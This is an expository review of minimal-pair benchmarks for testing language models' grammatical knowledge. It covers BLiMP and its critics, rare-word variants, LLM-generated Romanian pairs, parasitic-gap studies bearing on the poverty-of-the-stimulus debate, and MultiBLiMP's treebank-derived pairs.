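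Recent experiments with invented words give stronger evidence that models learn something general. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* taught the word *wug* to two versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts pictures as well as text. The models were shown pictures of one imaginary creature for *wug* and several for *wugs*, with otherwise identical captions, and only their entries for the two new words were changed. Each word was a single token, so the final *-s* gave the models no clue to number. They then chose the right verb for the new words more often than chance, even with three attractors, though they did better with real nouns. They could not have learned this from seeing *wugs* next to *are*, because the training changed only what they had stored for the two words and the captions were otherwise identical.

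Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, looked for the subject-verb agreement rule inside a 70-million-parameter model and identified internal features that mark a noun as plural. When they removed these features from a plural subject, the model produced a singular verb. Experiments on two larger models gave similar results. They remark that even small language models rarely, if ever, write ungrammatical sentences.

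Attractors still influence newer models, even where they no longer cause errors. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) tested eleven models with up to four billion parameters on sentences from a reading experiment. In \**The slogan on the poster unsurprisingly were designed*, changing *poster* to *posters* made the wrong verb, *were*, about five times as probable on average. People also read the wrong verb faster after that change. But the paper's figures imply that *was* remained about thirty times as probable as *were*, so a test that only compares the two verbs' probabilities would usually count the model as correct.

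The models were less consistent when the verb was inside a relative clause, as in \**The marines who the officer want to promote*. Their predictions differed from one another, and none matched the full pattern of human reading times. Earlier tests that used only prepositional phrases had suggested a closer match between models and people.

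## BLiMP, a benchmark generated from templates, and its critics

Subject-verb agreement is one of the easiest rules to test, because changing the verb form is enough to make a sentence ungrammatical. *BLiMP*, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), applied the template method to much more of English grammar. It covers 67 contrasts, called *paradigms*, with 1,000 pairs of sentences for each. Researchers have since made similar benchmarks for Dutch, Russian, Turkish and other languages.

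### From slots to a finished pair

The paradigms belong to twelve groups, including these six:

| Group | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of determiner and noun | *Rachelle had bought that chair* | \**Rachelle had bought that chairs* |
| Agreement of reflexive pronouns | *Many girls insulted themselves* | \**Many girls insulted herself* |
| Argument structure (what a verb combines with) | *Rose wasn't disturbing Mark* | \**Rose wasn't boasting Mark* |
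| Negative polarity (words like *ever*) | *The truck has clearly tipped over* | \**The truck has ever tipped over* |
| Islands (phrases that a question word cannot leave) | *Which bikes is John fixing?* | \**Which is John fixing bikes?* |
| Quantifiers | *No boy knew fewer than six guys* | \**No boy knew at most six guys* |

The template for the sentence about the truck has slots for a subject, an auxiliary verb, an adverb and a verb phrase. In outline, the program first draws a verb, here *tip over*, from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 entries. Marvin and Linzen's templates had used fewer than 200 words. Each entry is annotated for grammar and meaning, and the program uses these annotations to determine whether the verb needs an object and what kind of subject suits it. *Tip over* needs no object, and a truck can be its subject. The program adds the auxiliary *has*, then puts *clearly*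 in the adverb slot of one sentence and *ever* in the other. When a verb takes an object or a clause, the program generates that too and uses it in both sentences.

The two sentences in each BLiMP pair have the same number of vocabulary entries and, apart from word order, differ in at most one of them. This controls for length but limits what BLiMP can cover. Ellipsis, for example, usually shortens a sentence, so only a few special cases fit. Warstadt and colleagues thought they had to generate the sentences artificially to get enough unacceptable ones and to isolate one contrast at a time. They believed the method of changing verbs in Wikipedia sentences did not extend beyond agreement.

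To check that speakers notice the contrasts, the researchers used Mechanical Turk to collect 20 judgments on each of five pairs per paradigm. The majority judgment matched the label on 96.4% of the pairs, and individual judgments matched it 88.6% of the time. A paradigm passed if the majority judgment matched the label on at least four of its five pairs. The researchers dropped the two paradigms that failed.

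This check covered 335 of the 67,000 pairs, or one in 200. It will usually catch a template that always produces faulty pairs, but not one that does so only with certain words. If a fifth of a paradigm's pairs were faulty and the crowd recognised every faulty one, the paradigm would still pass about 74% of the time. Checking every pair by hand would be expensive, so researchers have also tried using language models to check them. Some contrasts that passed are weak. Individuals preferred *Who have many women's touring Spain embarrassed* to \**Who have many women's touring embarrassed Spain* only 61% of the time.

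GPT-2 scored 81.5% on BLiMP, an LSTM scored 69.8%, and a model that counts sequences of up to five words scored 61.2%. Warstadt and colleagues concluded from the last score that BLiMP probably cannot be solved from neighbouring words alone.

### Running around glaciers

Even with detailed annotations, the program produces implausible sentences like *Sam ran around some glaciers*. Warstadt and colleagues argue that this does no harm because both sentences in a pair are equally implausible, so any difference in probability must come from the grammar.

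The argument works well for pairs like *that chair* and *that chairs*, where the two sentences describe the same situation. It is weaker when the sentences contain different verbs or nouns. BLiMP pairs *Some glaciers are vaporizing* with \**Some glaciers are scaring*, but the two verbs may not be equally likely to be used about glaciers. In another paradigm, *Danielle visited Irene* is acceptable and \**The eye visited Irene* is not, because only living things visit people. This pair tests the contrast between a normal sentence and an odd one, which is weaker if the program also makes the first sentence odd.

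Implausibility can interfere even when only one small word differs. Hu and colleagues (2025) propose that an ungrammatical string gets its probability from all the messages a speaker might have intended. They compare *Cordelia went to the store herself* with the ungrammatical \**He went to the store herself*. The second is one slip away from *He went to the store himself*, a much likelier message than anything about Cordelia.

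Some invented numbers show how an odd but grammatical sentence can be less probable than its ungrammatical partner in this way. Suppose the good sentence's message has a probability of 10<sup>−12</sup> and any particular slip has a probability of 10<sup>−3</sup>. As a slip for the same message, the partner has a probability of 10<sup>−15</sup>, which makes the good sentence a thousand times as probable. But if the partner is also one slip away from an ordinary sentence with a probability of 10<sup>−8</sup>, it gains another 10<sup>−11</sup> and becomes ten times as probable as the good sentence. A model with perfect knowledge of grammar would then fail the pair. The less plausible the good sentence is, the more easily this can happen.

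In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) objected to the glacier defence partly because an earlier experiment had found that implausibility may influence people's choices between two sentences too.

### Smaller suites modelled on experiments

Another approach uses fewer sentences and controls them more tightly. In *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020) assembled 34 test suites, nearly all adapted from published studies. A suite typically has 20 to 30 items, and most items have four versions instead of two.

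One suite uses sentences like *The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home*. Readers stumble at *found* because they have taken *kicked* as the main verb. Changing *kicked* to *forgotten*, or inserting *who was* before it, prevents the misreading. To pass, a model must give *found* a higher probability after either change, and replacing *kicked* with *forgotten* must raise that probability less when *who was* is already there. A model that favors *found* after *forgotten* only because the two words fit together better would fail this last condition. Because a model must meet several conditions at once, guessing scores only about 25% on average. The researchers designed most suites so that counting five-word sequences would not help, and their model based on such counts stayed near chance.

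They used the suites to test whether models with better perplexity also know more syntax. They trained several kinds of model on newspaper text of four sizes, from 1 million to 42 million words. One was a recurrent neural network grammar, which learns from sentences together with their syntactic trees. Its perplexity was worse than a plain LSTM's at every size (69.6 against 57.1 on the largest; lower is better), but on average it did clearly better on the syntactic tests. This shows that ranking models by perplexity can put them in the wrong order for syntax, although the two models did not learn on equal terms, because the trees gave the grammar information that the LSTM lacked.

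Results on the two benchmarks also suggested different explanations for good performance. Warstadt and colleagues thought that the amount of training text mattered most, while Hu and colleagues found that the type of model mattered more. The two studies compared different models, so the test sentences may not explain the disagreement.

Careful construction limits coverage. The 34 suites cover 16 of the 47 phenomena in a standard syntax textbook, and each item in a 25-item suite accounts for four percentage points of the score. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2021) made the same tradeoff in *Controlled Evaluation of Grammatical Knowledge in Mandarin Chinese Language Models*, writing about 30 items by hand for each suite because they suspected that the semantically odd sentences in CLiMP, a generated Chinese benchmark, added noise.

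### Passing with simple rules

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues mainly questioned what success on BLiMP proves. Some researchers train models on roughly as much language as a child hears and argue that a good score shows such a learner can acquire human-like grammar. That conclusion does not follow if a model can score well without human-like grammar. The critics believe it can, because the 1,000 pairs in each paradigm have essentially the same structure.

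In four of BLiMP's six paradigms for subject-verb agreement, the subject is right next to the verb. The other two put another noun between them, but the subject is always the first noun in the sentence. A model that matched every verb to the first noun would therefore pass all six. The tests of reflexive pronouns are easier still, since only one noun comes before *himself* or *themselves*.

For all 67 BLiMP paradigms, the critics wrote rules that use no grammatical structure, such as choosing the shorter sentence or the one without *ever*. These rules averaged 84.35%, more than GPT-2 had scored. On Zorro, a similar benchmark with a child's vocabulary, they averaged 93.97%. Picking the sentence whose third-to-last word is *the* solves one Zorro paradigm about islands.

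These scores show how uniform the sentences are, but they are poor evidence that language models pass in the same way. The critics knew the right answers when they wrote the rules, and they used a different rule wherever they needed one. For one paradigm about reflexives the rule is to choose the shorter sentence, and for another the longer. A language model has to use the same probabilities for all 67 paradigms, without being told the right answers. The critics claim only that it is hard to rule out that models follow their rules.

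Matching the verb to the first noun is a more serious possibility, because a model could learn to do this from ordinary text. Another template can test for it. In sentences like Marvin and Linzen's *The bankers knew the officer smiles*, matching the first noun would give the wrong verb, yet their LSTM almost always chose the right one.

BLiMP itself sometimes exposes such habits by testing a rule in two paradigms with opposite correct answers. In one, *Nina has learned who most men sound like* is acceptable, but replacing *who* with *that* makes it unacceptable. In the other, *that* is right and the question word is wrong. A model that always preferred *that* would score 0% on the first and 100% on the second. The LSTM scored 43% and 97%, and Warstadt and colleagues concluded that one should consider several paradigms before deciding that a model has learned a rule.

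The critics also trained two simple models on speech addressed to children, one that counted sequences of up to five words and one that counted sequences of up to five parts of speech. They compared these with BabyBERTa, a neural model trained on the same material. At least one of the simple models beat BabyBERTa on about a third of BLiMP's paradigms. But BabyBERTa averaged only 60.7%, and the word-counting model 50.7%, which is no better than guessing. The critics emphasize that at least one of the simple models was right on 68.3% of pairs, but at least one of two unrelated guessers with the same accuracies would be right on about 69%. The experiment is stronger evidence against the claims made for BabyBERTa than against BLiMP.

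Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend replacing BLiMP with sentences from Adger's textbook and *Linguistic Inquiry* that Sprouse and colleagues had tested. These sentences cover 255 contrasts, compared with BLiMP's 67, and linguists wrote them to be plausible. After a correction for length and word frequency, a model that counts three-word sequences did about as well on them as BabyBERTa. Each sentence has eight versions that differ only in their words, and most models' scores varied nearly twice as much across these versions as people's ratings did. Some of this variation is expected, since a sentence's probability depends on its words.

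The surveys of speakers had shown that some labels in this collection are doubtful. For example, the collection marks *Sarah accurately counted the change* as unacceptable, but people rated it almost exactly as high as *Sarah counted the change accurately*.

### The same templates with rare words

BLiMP's vocabulary is large for a template test, but most of its words are common, and 20 of them make up 14.3% of its nouns, verbs and adjectives. A model might do well only because it has often seen these words. Agreement scores were already known to depend on the choice of verbs. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) tested the effect of word frequency across the whole benchmark by regenerating all 67 paradigms with common, rare and very rare vocabularies. The common words occur about 3 to 300 times in a million words of text, the rare ones once in roughly 600,000 to 4 million words, and the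 very rare ones once in 6 million to 63 million.

A passive sentence with common words might be *Andrea isn't avoided by Irene*, and one with very rare words might be *These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman*. The unacceptable version of the second sentence has *lolled* instead of *lugged*.

White and Arase tested seven open models with up to 72 billion parameters, all without instruction tuning. The average log-probability per word was 2.58 lower with the rarest words than with the most common. If they used natural logarithms, as is usual, words became, on average, about thirteen times less probable. Yet accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points between the common and the very rare vocabulary, depending on the model. A rare word that appears in both sentences lowers both scores, so its effect largely cancels out, as with *taxidermist* in the earlier example.

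Familiar word combinations do not explain the models' success either. White and Arase looked up pairs of related words, such as a verb and its object, in a large corpus of American English. The corpus lacked 9.3% of the pairs in the original BLiMP and 86.3% of those in the very rare version, yet average accuracy was only 3.7 points lower on the very rare version.

The average change is small, but there are large changes in individual paradigms. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from common to very rare words for six of the models. The last column uses another method, which is to ask the model whether each sentence is grammatically acceptable and compare the probabilities it assigns to "Yes".

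| Example with rare or very rare words | By log-probability | By yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| *These enterprisers were lugged* / \**lolled by the gasman* | −14.1 | −15.1 |
| *Every songster imagines a bhikkhuni edifies herself* / \**A bhikkhuni imagines every songster edifies herself* | −9.9 | −17.9 |
| *Shysters thieve* / \**Shysters chasten* | −1.6 | −14.4 |
| *Every opa isn't slicing himself* / \**itself* | −7.5 | −8.5 |
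| *A yokel that nationalizes the maskers chafes* / \**chafe* | +9.1 | +5.0 |

Most of the losses occur where the right choice depends on a fact about a particular word. Rejecting *lolled by the gasman* requires knowing that *loll* takes no object, and the second example requires knowing that a *bhikkhuni* is a woman. The yokel sentence requires no such knowledge, because the noun's ending shows its number. Rare words even helped there, probably by removing misleading combinations. In a sentence about a lieutenant "who had shoved most sergeants", the familiar sequence *sergeants have* favors the wrong verb more than *zombis have* does in the version with very rare words.

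People also had trouble with rare words. Three native speakers judged 720 pairs from twelve paradigms. In the eight paradigms chosen because models did worse with rarer words, the speakers could not decide on 15.6% of the pairs with common words and 32.5% of those with very rare ones. When they did decide, their agreement with the labels fell from 97.7% to 87.7%. The speakers did not know, for instance, that an *opa* is a grandfather. On these paradigms, the models' accuracy on the yes-or-no question fell by 6.7 points. It still fell by 4.2 points when White and Arase kept only the pairs whose labels at least two speakers had supported, so unclear test items account for some of the loss but not all.

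The results support BLiMP's defenders on the main point about odd sentences, since most of the contrasts hold even when the sentences are bizarre and the word combinations new. But they also support the complaint by Vázquez Martínez and colleagues that such benchmarks mix tests of grammar with tests of vocabulary. A low score for the passive may mean that a model has not learned the passive, or that it has not learned the verb *loll*. FreqBLiMP does not answer their other complaint, because it uses the same sentence structures as BLiMP, so matching the verb to the first noun would work just as well with nouns like *yokels* and *maskers*.

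A paradigm's score can also depend heavily on which common words are chosen. Six of the seven models did worse on the new common-word version than on the original BLiMP. The larger Llama model lost 4.2 points this way and only 1.4 more when the words became very rare. Average accuracy fell from 71.0% to 46.8% in one paradigm, which includes *All girls are tedious to treasure*. The ungrammatical counterpart of that sentence contains the familiar phrase *supposed to*.

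### Why large models still score in the seventies

When scored by log-probability, the seven models averaged between 74.9% and 78.1% across the three vocabularies. Size made little difference, and the larger Qwen model did slightly worse than the smaller one. Even on the original BLiMP, the models scored between 78.4% and 81.9%, about the same as GPT-2 in 2019, although the largest has about 90 times as many parameters as GPT-2. The measure is a more likely explanation for this lack of improvement than models having learned no more English grammar since 2019.

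Seven of the 67 paradigms lower the average considerably. With common words, the models scored below 50% on each of these seven, averaging 35%. Perfect scores on them would have raised overall accuracy from about 77% to 84%. Results so far below chance suggest that something in the sentences draws the models towards the wrong answer.

On the sentences about what Nina has learned, for example, the models scored 24.7% when the question word was right and 96.0% when *that* was right, an average of about 60%. *That* is very common after *learned*, so when the question word is right, the wrong sentence probably gains an early advantage. Its error appears only at the end, where *sound like* has no object, and the penalty there has to outweigh that advantage.

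Asking the model directly avoids some of these effects. The next table gives average accuracy across the three vocabularies.

| Model | Log-probability | Yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, small | 77.3% | 52.9% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 77.4% | 81.1% |
| The same, trained to follow instructions | 58.9% | 88.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 77.9% | 81.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 76.6% | 85.9% |
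| The same, trained to follow instructions | 75.2% | 87.2% |

The instruction-trained Gemma model scores best on the direct question and worst by log-probability. White and Arase suggest that instruction training changes the probabilities a model assigns to sentences outside a conversation, without removing its knowledge of grammar. The small Gemma model does little better than guessing on the direct question, but its log-probabilities show that it can distinguish many of the same sentences. The direct question also doesn't remove the effect of rare words, which lowered every model's accuracy on it.

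### Written by linguists, extended by machine

Newer benchmarks often combine careful writing with automatic generation. The Dutch BLiMP-NL has ten handwritten pairs per paradigm and 90 generated semi-automatically and checked by hand. *BLiMP-RO* (Popa, Feroiu and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach for Romanian, but uses a language model instead of templates.

They wrote about ten pairs for each of 50 phenomena, including some that English lacks. Romanian requires a double negative, for example, so "nobody came" is *Nimeni nu a venit*, literally "nobody not has come". At least 50 native speakers judged each pair and chose the intended sentence 96% of the time. The researchers kept 493 distinct pairs, then gave examples to Claude Opus 5.5, which wrote 6,000 more. Two or three people checked each new pair, and the researchers kept the 5,942 on which all the checkers agreed. People checked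 every pair in the benchmark, instead of one in 200.

To compare models, Popa and colleagues use a score that subtracts the effect of word frequency from the log-probability and divides by length.

| Model | Linguists' pairs | Generated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERT (Romanian) | 92% | 95% |
| RoGPT2 (Romanian) | 90% | 94% |
| EuroLLM (multilingual) | 82% | 91% |
| Salamandra (multilingual) | 82% | 90% |
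| GPT-BERT, trained on 10 million words of video captions | 77% | 74% |
| Three-word sequences from the same captions | 61% | 58% |

The two sets rank the models almost identically, so the generated pairs are a reasonable substitute for comparing models. They are less suitable for judging how close a model comes to perfect knowledge, because all four models trained on large amounts of text scored higher on them, by up to nine points. The two models trained only on captions scored slightly lower. Claude may have tended to write sentences that other models find easy to predict, and the stricter filtering may also have removed difficult pairs. The bottom row, the kind of simple comparison BLiMP's critics had asked for, shows that a model can't pass either set using short word sequences alone.

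## Parasitic gaps, a construction that corpora hardly contain

Many constructions in BLiMP are common enough for a corpus to supply at least the grammatical sentence of each pair. Parasitic gaps are so rare that even grammatical examples are hard to find in a corpus. An example is *Which report did you file without reading?* The question has two *gaps*, places where an object is missing, one after *file* and one after *reading*. The phrase *which report*, the *filler*, is understood as the object of both verbs.

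The gap after *file* is ordinary, as in *Which report did you file?* The gap after *reading* is inside an island, a phrase that a question word normally cannot leave. If *file* has its own object, the sentence is ungrammatical: \**Which report did you file the letter without reading?* Linguists call the gap after *reading* parasitic because it depends on the gap after *file*.

The parasitic gap can also come before the ordinary gap. In *I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon*, the parasitic gap follows *talking to*, inside the subject, and the ordinary gap follows *annoy*. The sentence means that John's talking to a certain person will soon annoy that person. Filling the ordinary gap with *you* makes the sentence ungrammatical: \**I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon*.

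### Why rare sentences matter

Maxfield and McDaniel (1991), in *What Do Children Know Without Learning?*, called parasitic gaps "extremely rare in language use" but gave no count. Wilcox, Futrell and Levy (2021), in *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability*, counted gaps in about a million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. They found 21,041 in subject position, 11,657 in object position and 5,179 in prepositional phrases, but did not count parasitic gaps separately.

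People seldom encounter these sentences but still have intuitions about them, so linguists use them in the *argument from the poverty of the stimulus*. Children hear few parasitic gaps, if any, and nobody tells them which versions are ungrammatical. What they hear would also fit a simpler rule, that each filler goes with exactly one gap. According to the argument, if children still grow up knowing the more complicated rule, they must have been born with something that favours it.

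Critics usually reply that the input may contain more evidence than linguists notice. Researchers can test this with language models, which learn from text and have no built-in rules about gaps. If a model learns the rule from as many words as a child hears, the argument loses its force for this construction. The test has to use constructed sentences, because the old objections to corpora, that they are finite and lack negative data, apply most strongly here.

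### The effect of a question word

Both sides measure *surprisal*, written S, which is the negative base-2 log-probability of a word in its context. Its unit is the bit, and each additional bit means the word is half as probable.

Wilcox and colleagues compared sentences like *I know what the lion devoured yesterday* and \**I know that the lion devoured yesterday*. A model that has learned that gaps need fillers should find *yesterday* less surprising after *what*. If the lion devoured *the gazelle*, those words should be more surprising after *what*, because the model was expecting a gap. The researchers call the difference the *wh-effect*:

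wh-effect = S(word | *what* or *who* earlier) − S(same word | *that* earlier).

It should be negative just after a gap and positive where an object fills the place of one.

They tested four neural models, including GPT-2, GPT-3 and Gulordava and colleagues' LSTM, and all showed both effects. The effects persisted when up to five clauses separated the filler from the gap, although only nine of about 100,000 sentences in a collection of speech to children had four layers of embedded clauses. The models also largely respected islands. In 24 of 28 tests, the filler had significantly less influence on a gap inside an island than on one outside. The researchers also checked whether complicated phrases simply weakened the influence of any earlier word. Inside most of the same islands, *baroness* still made *her* more likely.

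Wilcox and colleagues concluded that islands no longer support the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. But they did not test parasitic gaps, and their results were weaker for subject islands, where the parasitic gap occurs in the example about John's talking.

### A difference of differences

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, replied with tests of parasitic gaps. They first asked whether the model preferred the grammatical continuation, *soon*, to the ungrammatical one, *you*:

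Δ<sub>who</sub> = S(*you* | *who* earlier) − S(*soon* | *who* earlier) > 0.

This *direct preference* is unfair if *you* is simply a more common word than *soon*. They therefore calculated the same difference for a sentence with *that* and compared the two:

Δ<sub>who</sub> − Δ<sub>that</sub> > 0.

This is the *difference-in-differences* measure. It requires only that the model favour a gap more strongly after *who* than after *that*. The surprisals in this example are invented.

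| Beginning of the sentence | *soon* comes next | *you* comes next |
|---|---|---|
| *I know who John's talking to is going to annoy* | 12 bits (grammatical) | 6 bits (ungrammatical) |
| *I know that John's talking to Mary is going to annoy* | 15 bits (ungrammatical) | 5 bits (grammatical) |

The direct preference is 6 − 12 = −6, so the model fails. It assigns the ungrammatical continuation 64 times the probability of the grammatical one. But the difference in differences is (6 − 12) − (5 − 15) = 4, so the model succeeds by that measure. The wh-effects also have the right signs, at 12 − 15 = −3 for *soon* and 6 − 5 = 1 for *you*.

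Now suppose that *you* has a surprisal of 4 bits after *who* instead of 6. The difference in differences is still positive, at 2, but the wh-effect for *you* is −1, which is the wrong direction. The single score hides this failure because it is just one wh-effect minus the other:

Δ<sub>who</sub> − Δ<sub>that</sub> = wh-effect(*you*) − wh-effect(*soon*).

The two sides' methods are more similar than they look. Wilcox and colleagues had also tested statistically whether the effect of a filler depended on the presence of a gap, and Lan and colleagues based their measure on that test.

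### Failure on 8,064 sets of sentences

Lan and colleagues generated 8,064 sets of four sentences from a template and tested seven models. By direct preference, GPT-3 scored highest, at 40.9%, and no other model exceeded 18.1%. The difference in differences raised nearly all the scores, but the researchers found only the results of GPT-3 and another very large model, GPT-J, convincing. On this measure, GPT-2 scored just under 69%. A smaller model they had trained on Wikipedia scored 14.4%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A score this low would be expected if the model had learned to pair each filler with only one gap, since *who* would already be paired with the gap after *talking to*.

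The amount of training text matters as much as the scores. At 30,000 words a day, a child would need about eight years to hear as many words as the Wikipedia models were trained on, but 730 years to match GPT-2 and over 10,000 to match GPT-3. We would therefore learn little about children if the largest models succeeded, but more if they failed despite so much text.

A model can also fail because it learns poorly, even from good evidence. To test whether this was the cause, Lan and colleagues added 200 constructed sentences to the Wikipedia text and retrained their model. Some had parasitic gaps, and others had gaps in both halves of a coordination, as in *I know who John saw yesterday and kissed today*. The difference-in-differences score for parasitic gaps rose from 14.4% to 65.5%. Lan and colleagues tentatively concluded that the original text had contained too little evidence.

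However, the direct preference score rose only from 1.3% to 5.3%, and the researchers retrained the model only once. They had made the added sentences simpler than the test sentences so that memorising them would not be enough. But one added sentence was *I know who John's friendship with will annoy soon*. Some test sentences start with the same four words and also contain *annoy* and *soon*, so the model may have learned something about this template rather than about parasitic gaps in general.

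### Better sentences from another model

Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025) suspected that the test sentences were at fault. In *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance*, they pointed out that *John's talking to* can also mean "John is talking to", which would lead a reader to expect a different sentence. They also thought subjects like *Bob's decision to dance with* were needlessly complicated.

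Removing the sets with the ambiguous *John's talking to* pattern left 5,760 sets. On these, GPT-2's direct preference score rose from 5.6% to 7.0%, and its difference-in-differences score from 68.8% to 72.9%, so the ambiguity explains only a small part of the failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote ten new sets from a detailed template with simpler subjects such as *the story about*, and the researchers checked them by hand. GPT-2 scored 60% on direct preference and 80% on difference-in-differences, but with only ten sets, each one changes a score by ten percentage points.

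Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025) used a larger collection in a companion paper, *Exploring Gaps in the APS*. They had Gemini 2.5 write 40 sets of eight sentences, with each set covering every combination of *who* or *that*, first gap open or filled, and second gap open or filled. They rejected seven sets for unsuitable verbs, as in \**The audience believed who the picture of might have flattered greatly*, where *believed* cannot introduce a *who* clause. They tested only GPT-2 on the remaining 33 sets (264 sentences). The table shows the average effect of replacing *that* with *who*, with one set as an example.

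| Words after *The investigators know who/that* | Where they measured surprisal | Effect of *who*, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| *the story about is likely to damage severely* | *severely* | −2.61 |
| *the story about the politician is likely to damage severely* | *severely* | −3.50 |
| *the story about is likely to damage the campaign severely* | *the campaign* | +1.32 |
| *the story about the politician is likely to damage the campaign severely* | *the campaign* | +4.22 |

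All four effects were statistically significant, and three were in the predicted direction. The researchers had made no firm prediction for the third row, in which both versions are ungrammatical. They concluded that GPT-2 has robust knowledge of how fillers and gaps go together, even around parasitic gaps. They prefer direct pairs because the measured word stays the same and each comparison shows which part of the rule a model has trouble with.

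Their own results do not show that the difference in differences caused the earlier failure. On the new sentences, GPT-2 scored 87.9% by that measure, so the two methods largely agree. Only the direct preference remained at chance (51.5%).

Even the rise from 5.6% to 51.5% is hard to interpret. In one of the original sets, GPT-2's surprisal was about 4 bits for *you* and about 23 for *soon*. Across all the original sets, the two kinds of continuation differed by an average of 11.5 bits, a factor of nearly 3,000 in probability. The new sentences have less predictable objects, like *the campaign* instead of *you*, and the researchers added up the surprisals of both words. This raises the surprisal of the ungrammatical continuation regardless of what the model has learned about gaps.

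The second and fourth rows of the table have no parasitic gap, so they test ordinary questions. The first and third show that GPT-2 still predicts a gap after *damage* when there is already one after *about*, which is evidence against the idea that it allows only one gap per filler. However, a model could produce all four results with the crude rule that *who* makes any later gap more likely. Lan and colleagues had acknowledged the same weakness in their measure. The island tests suggest that GPT-2 is more selective than this, but the parasitic-gap sentences alone cannot rule out the crude rule.

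### Larger models and models trained like children

*Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (Johnsen, 2025) tested GPT-4 and Llama 3, both much larger than GPT-2, by having them rate sentences from 1 to 5. The sentences came in 80 sets, in English and Norwegian, and covered parasitic gaps and two other constructions. One set contained *Which organization did you donate money to because you believed in?* and versions of it with *it* in one or both gaps. GPT-4's ratings were almost perfect for the English parasitic gaps and somewhat worse for the Norwegian ones.

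The answer key is less certain than this result suggests. Johnsen first lists *Which organization did you donate money to because you believed in it?* as ungrammatical but later treats this type of sentence as well formed, which it is in ordinary English. A model asked for ratings can also draw on any linguistics papers about parasitic gaps in its training data.

These models are trained on far more text than any child hears, so their success does not settle the argument about innate knowledge. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviewed models trained on 100 million words or fewer. A small GPT-2 model trained on ten million words scored 65% on PoSH-Bench, a set of minimal pairs for constructions that feature in poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments. Bazin and colleagues concluded that results from such models have neither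 refuted the argument nor shown that innate grammar is necessary. They also noted that most of these models are trained on the same text several times, while a child hears each sentence once.

*Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) reports that models may use a shared internal representation for common and rare filler-gap constructions, though they need far more input than children do. If this extends to parasitic gaps, a model could learn much of what it needs to handle them from ordinary questions, and their rarity would matter less.

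### Who decides what is ungrammatical

Lan and colleagues chose examples that they thought speakers judged clearly, and Pistotti and colleagues checked theirs by hand. But the reason for the judgments is in dispute. According to *Frequency effects in subject islands*, a gap inside a subject sounds bad because speakers rarely ask about that part of a sentence, so listeners don't expect it. On this view, a second gap outside the subject often helps because it makes the sentence less unexpected. The asterisk would then mark an improbable sentence, as Bresnan suggested for some datives, and a model that gave it a low probability would be right for the same reason as people.

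Judgments also vary between speakers. Maxfield and McDaniel discuss *This is the girl that Grover gave a picture of to*, in which Grover gives a girl a picture of herself. Maxfield finds sentences of this kind completely ungrammatical, but McDaniel considers them as good as other parasitic gaps. If each had written a test for language models, they could have marked the same answer differently.

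## MultiBLiMP and minimal pairs made from treebank sentences

In many languages, nearly every page of text has examples of subject-verb agreement, unlike parasitic gaps, which are so rare that researchers have to construct them. Researchers can therefore test agreement by taking naturally occurring sentences and making each one ungrammatical with a single change. Linzen and colleagues did this with English sentences from Wikipedia, and Jumelet and colleagues extended the method to 101 languages in MultiBLiMP.

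In a MultiBLiMP pair, one sentence is attested and the other is not, and researchers disagree about whether to call such pairs natural or synthetic. *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) describes its own pairs as naturalistic, while *QFrBLiMP* (Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues, 2025) lists MultiBLiMP as synthetic. The French pairs in *QFrBLiMP* also come from constructed sentences, which linguists wrote as examples for a Quebec government website on correct usage.

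### From a treebank to a minimal pair

MultiBLiMP tests agreement in number, person and gender, using finite verbs such as *walks* and participles such as the French *arrivé* ("arrived"). A program makes its minimal pairs in four steps.

MultiBLiMP first finds a subject and its verb. It skips subjects whose parts are joined by words like *and*, because the parts may differ in number or gender. It also skips sentences that annotators have marked as containing typos or foreign words.

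The second step is to check that the language requires this agreement. The third is to replace the verb with a form that has the wrong feature, which the program finds in the treebanks or in UniMorph, a database of inflected words. For example, in the attested French sentence *L'argent qui devait financer le film n'est jamais arrivé* ("The money that was supposed to finance the film never arrived"), the program changed *arrivé* to the feminine *arrivée*, although *argent* is masculine. A sentence can yield several pairs, since *he is* can become both \**he are* and \**he am*.

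These steps produce 1.4 million pairs, which the fourth step reduces to a balanced set with at most 100 pairs for each combination of language, feature, verb type and word order. To keep easy sentences from dominating the set, the program weights each sentence by the inverse of how common its properties are. If a sentence's verb form occurs in 10% of the candidates and its distance between subject and verb occurs in 5%, its weight is 1 / (0.10 × 0.05) = 200. A sentence with two properties that each occur in half of the candidates has a weight of 4, so the program is 50 times less likely to draw it. Difficult sentences therefore affect the average more than they did in the Wikipedia study, but the score no longer estimates how often a model would get agreement right in ordinary text.

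### Checking that a language enforces agreement

With 101 languages, the researchers could not rely on their own knowledge of each grammar. They inferred the rules from the treebanks, by counting how often subjects and verbs share a feature. If a language enforces agreement, then

P(verb feature = *x* | noun feature = *x*, word order) ≈ 1.

For plural agreement, this is the share of plural subjects that have a plural verb. Word order is part of the condition because it can change the verb form. In Dutch, "you do" is *jij doet*, but the verb loses its *-t* when it comes before the subject, as in *doe jij*. The table compares Dutch with Turkish.

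| Subject | Verb form counted | Dutch | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural, before the verb | Plural | 0.989 | 0.161 |
| Plural, after the verb | Plural | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| Singular, before the verb | Singular | 0.988 | 0.975 |
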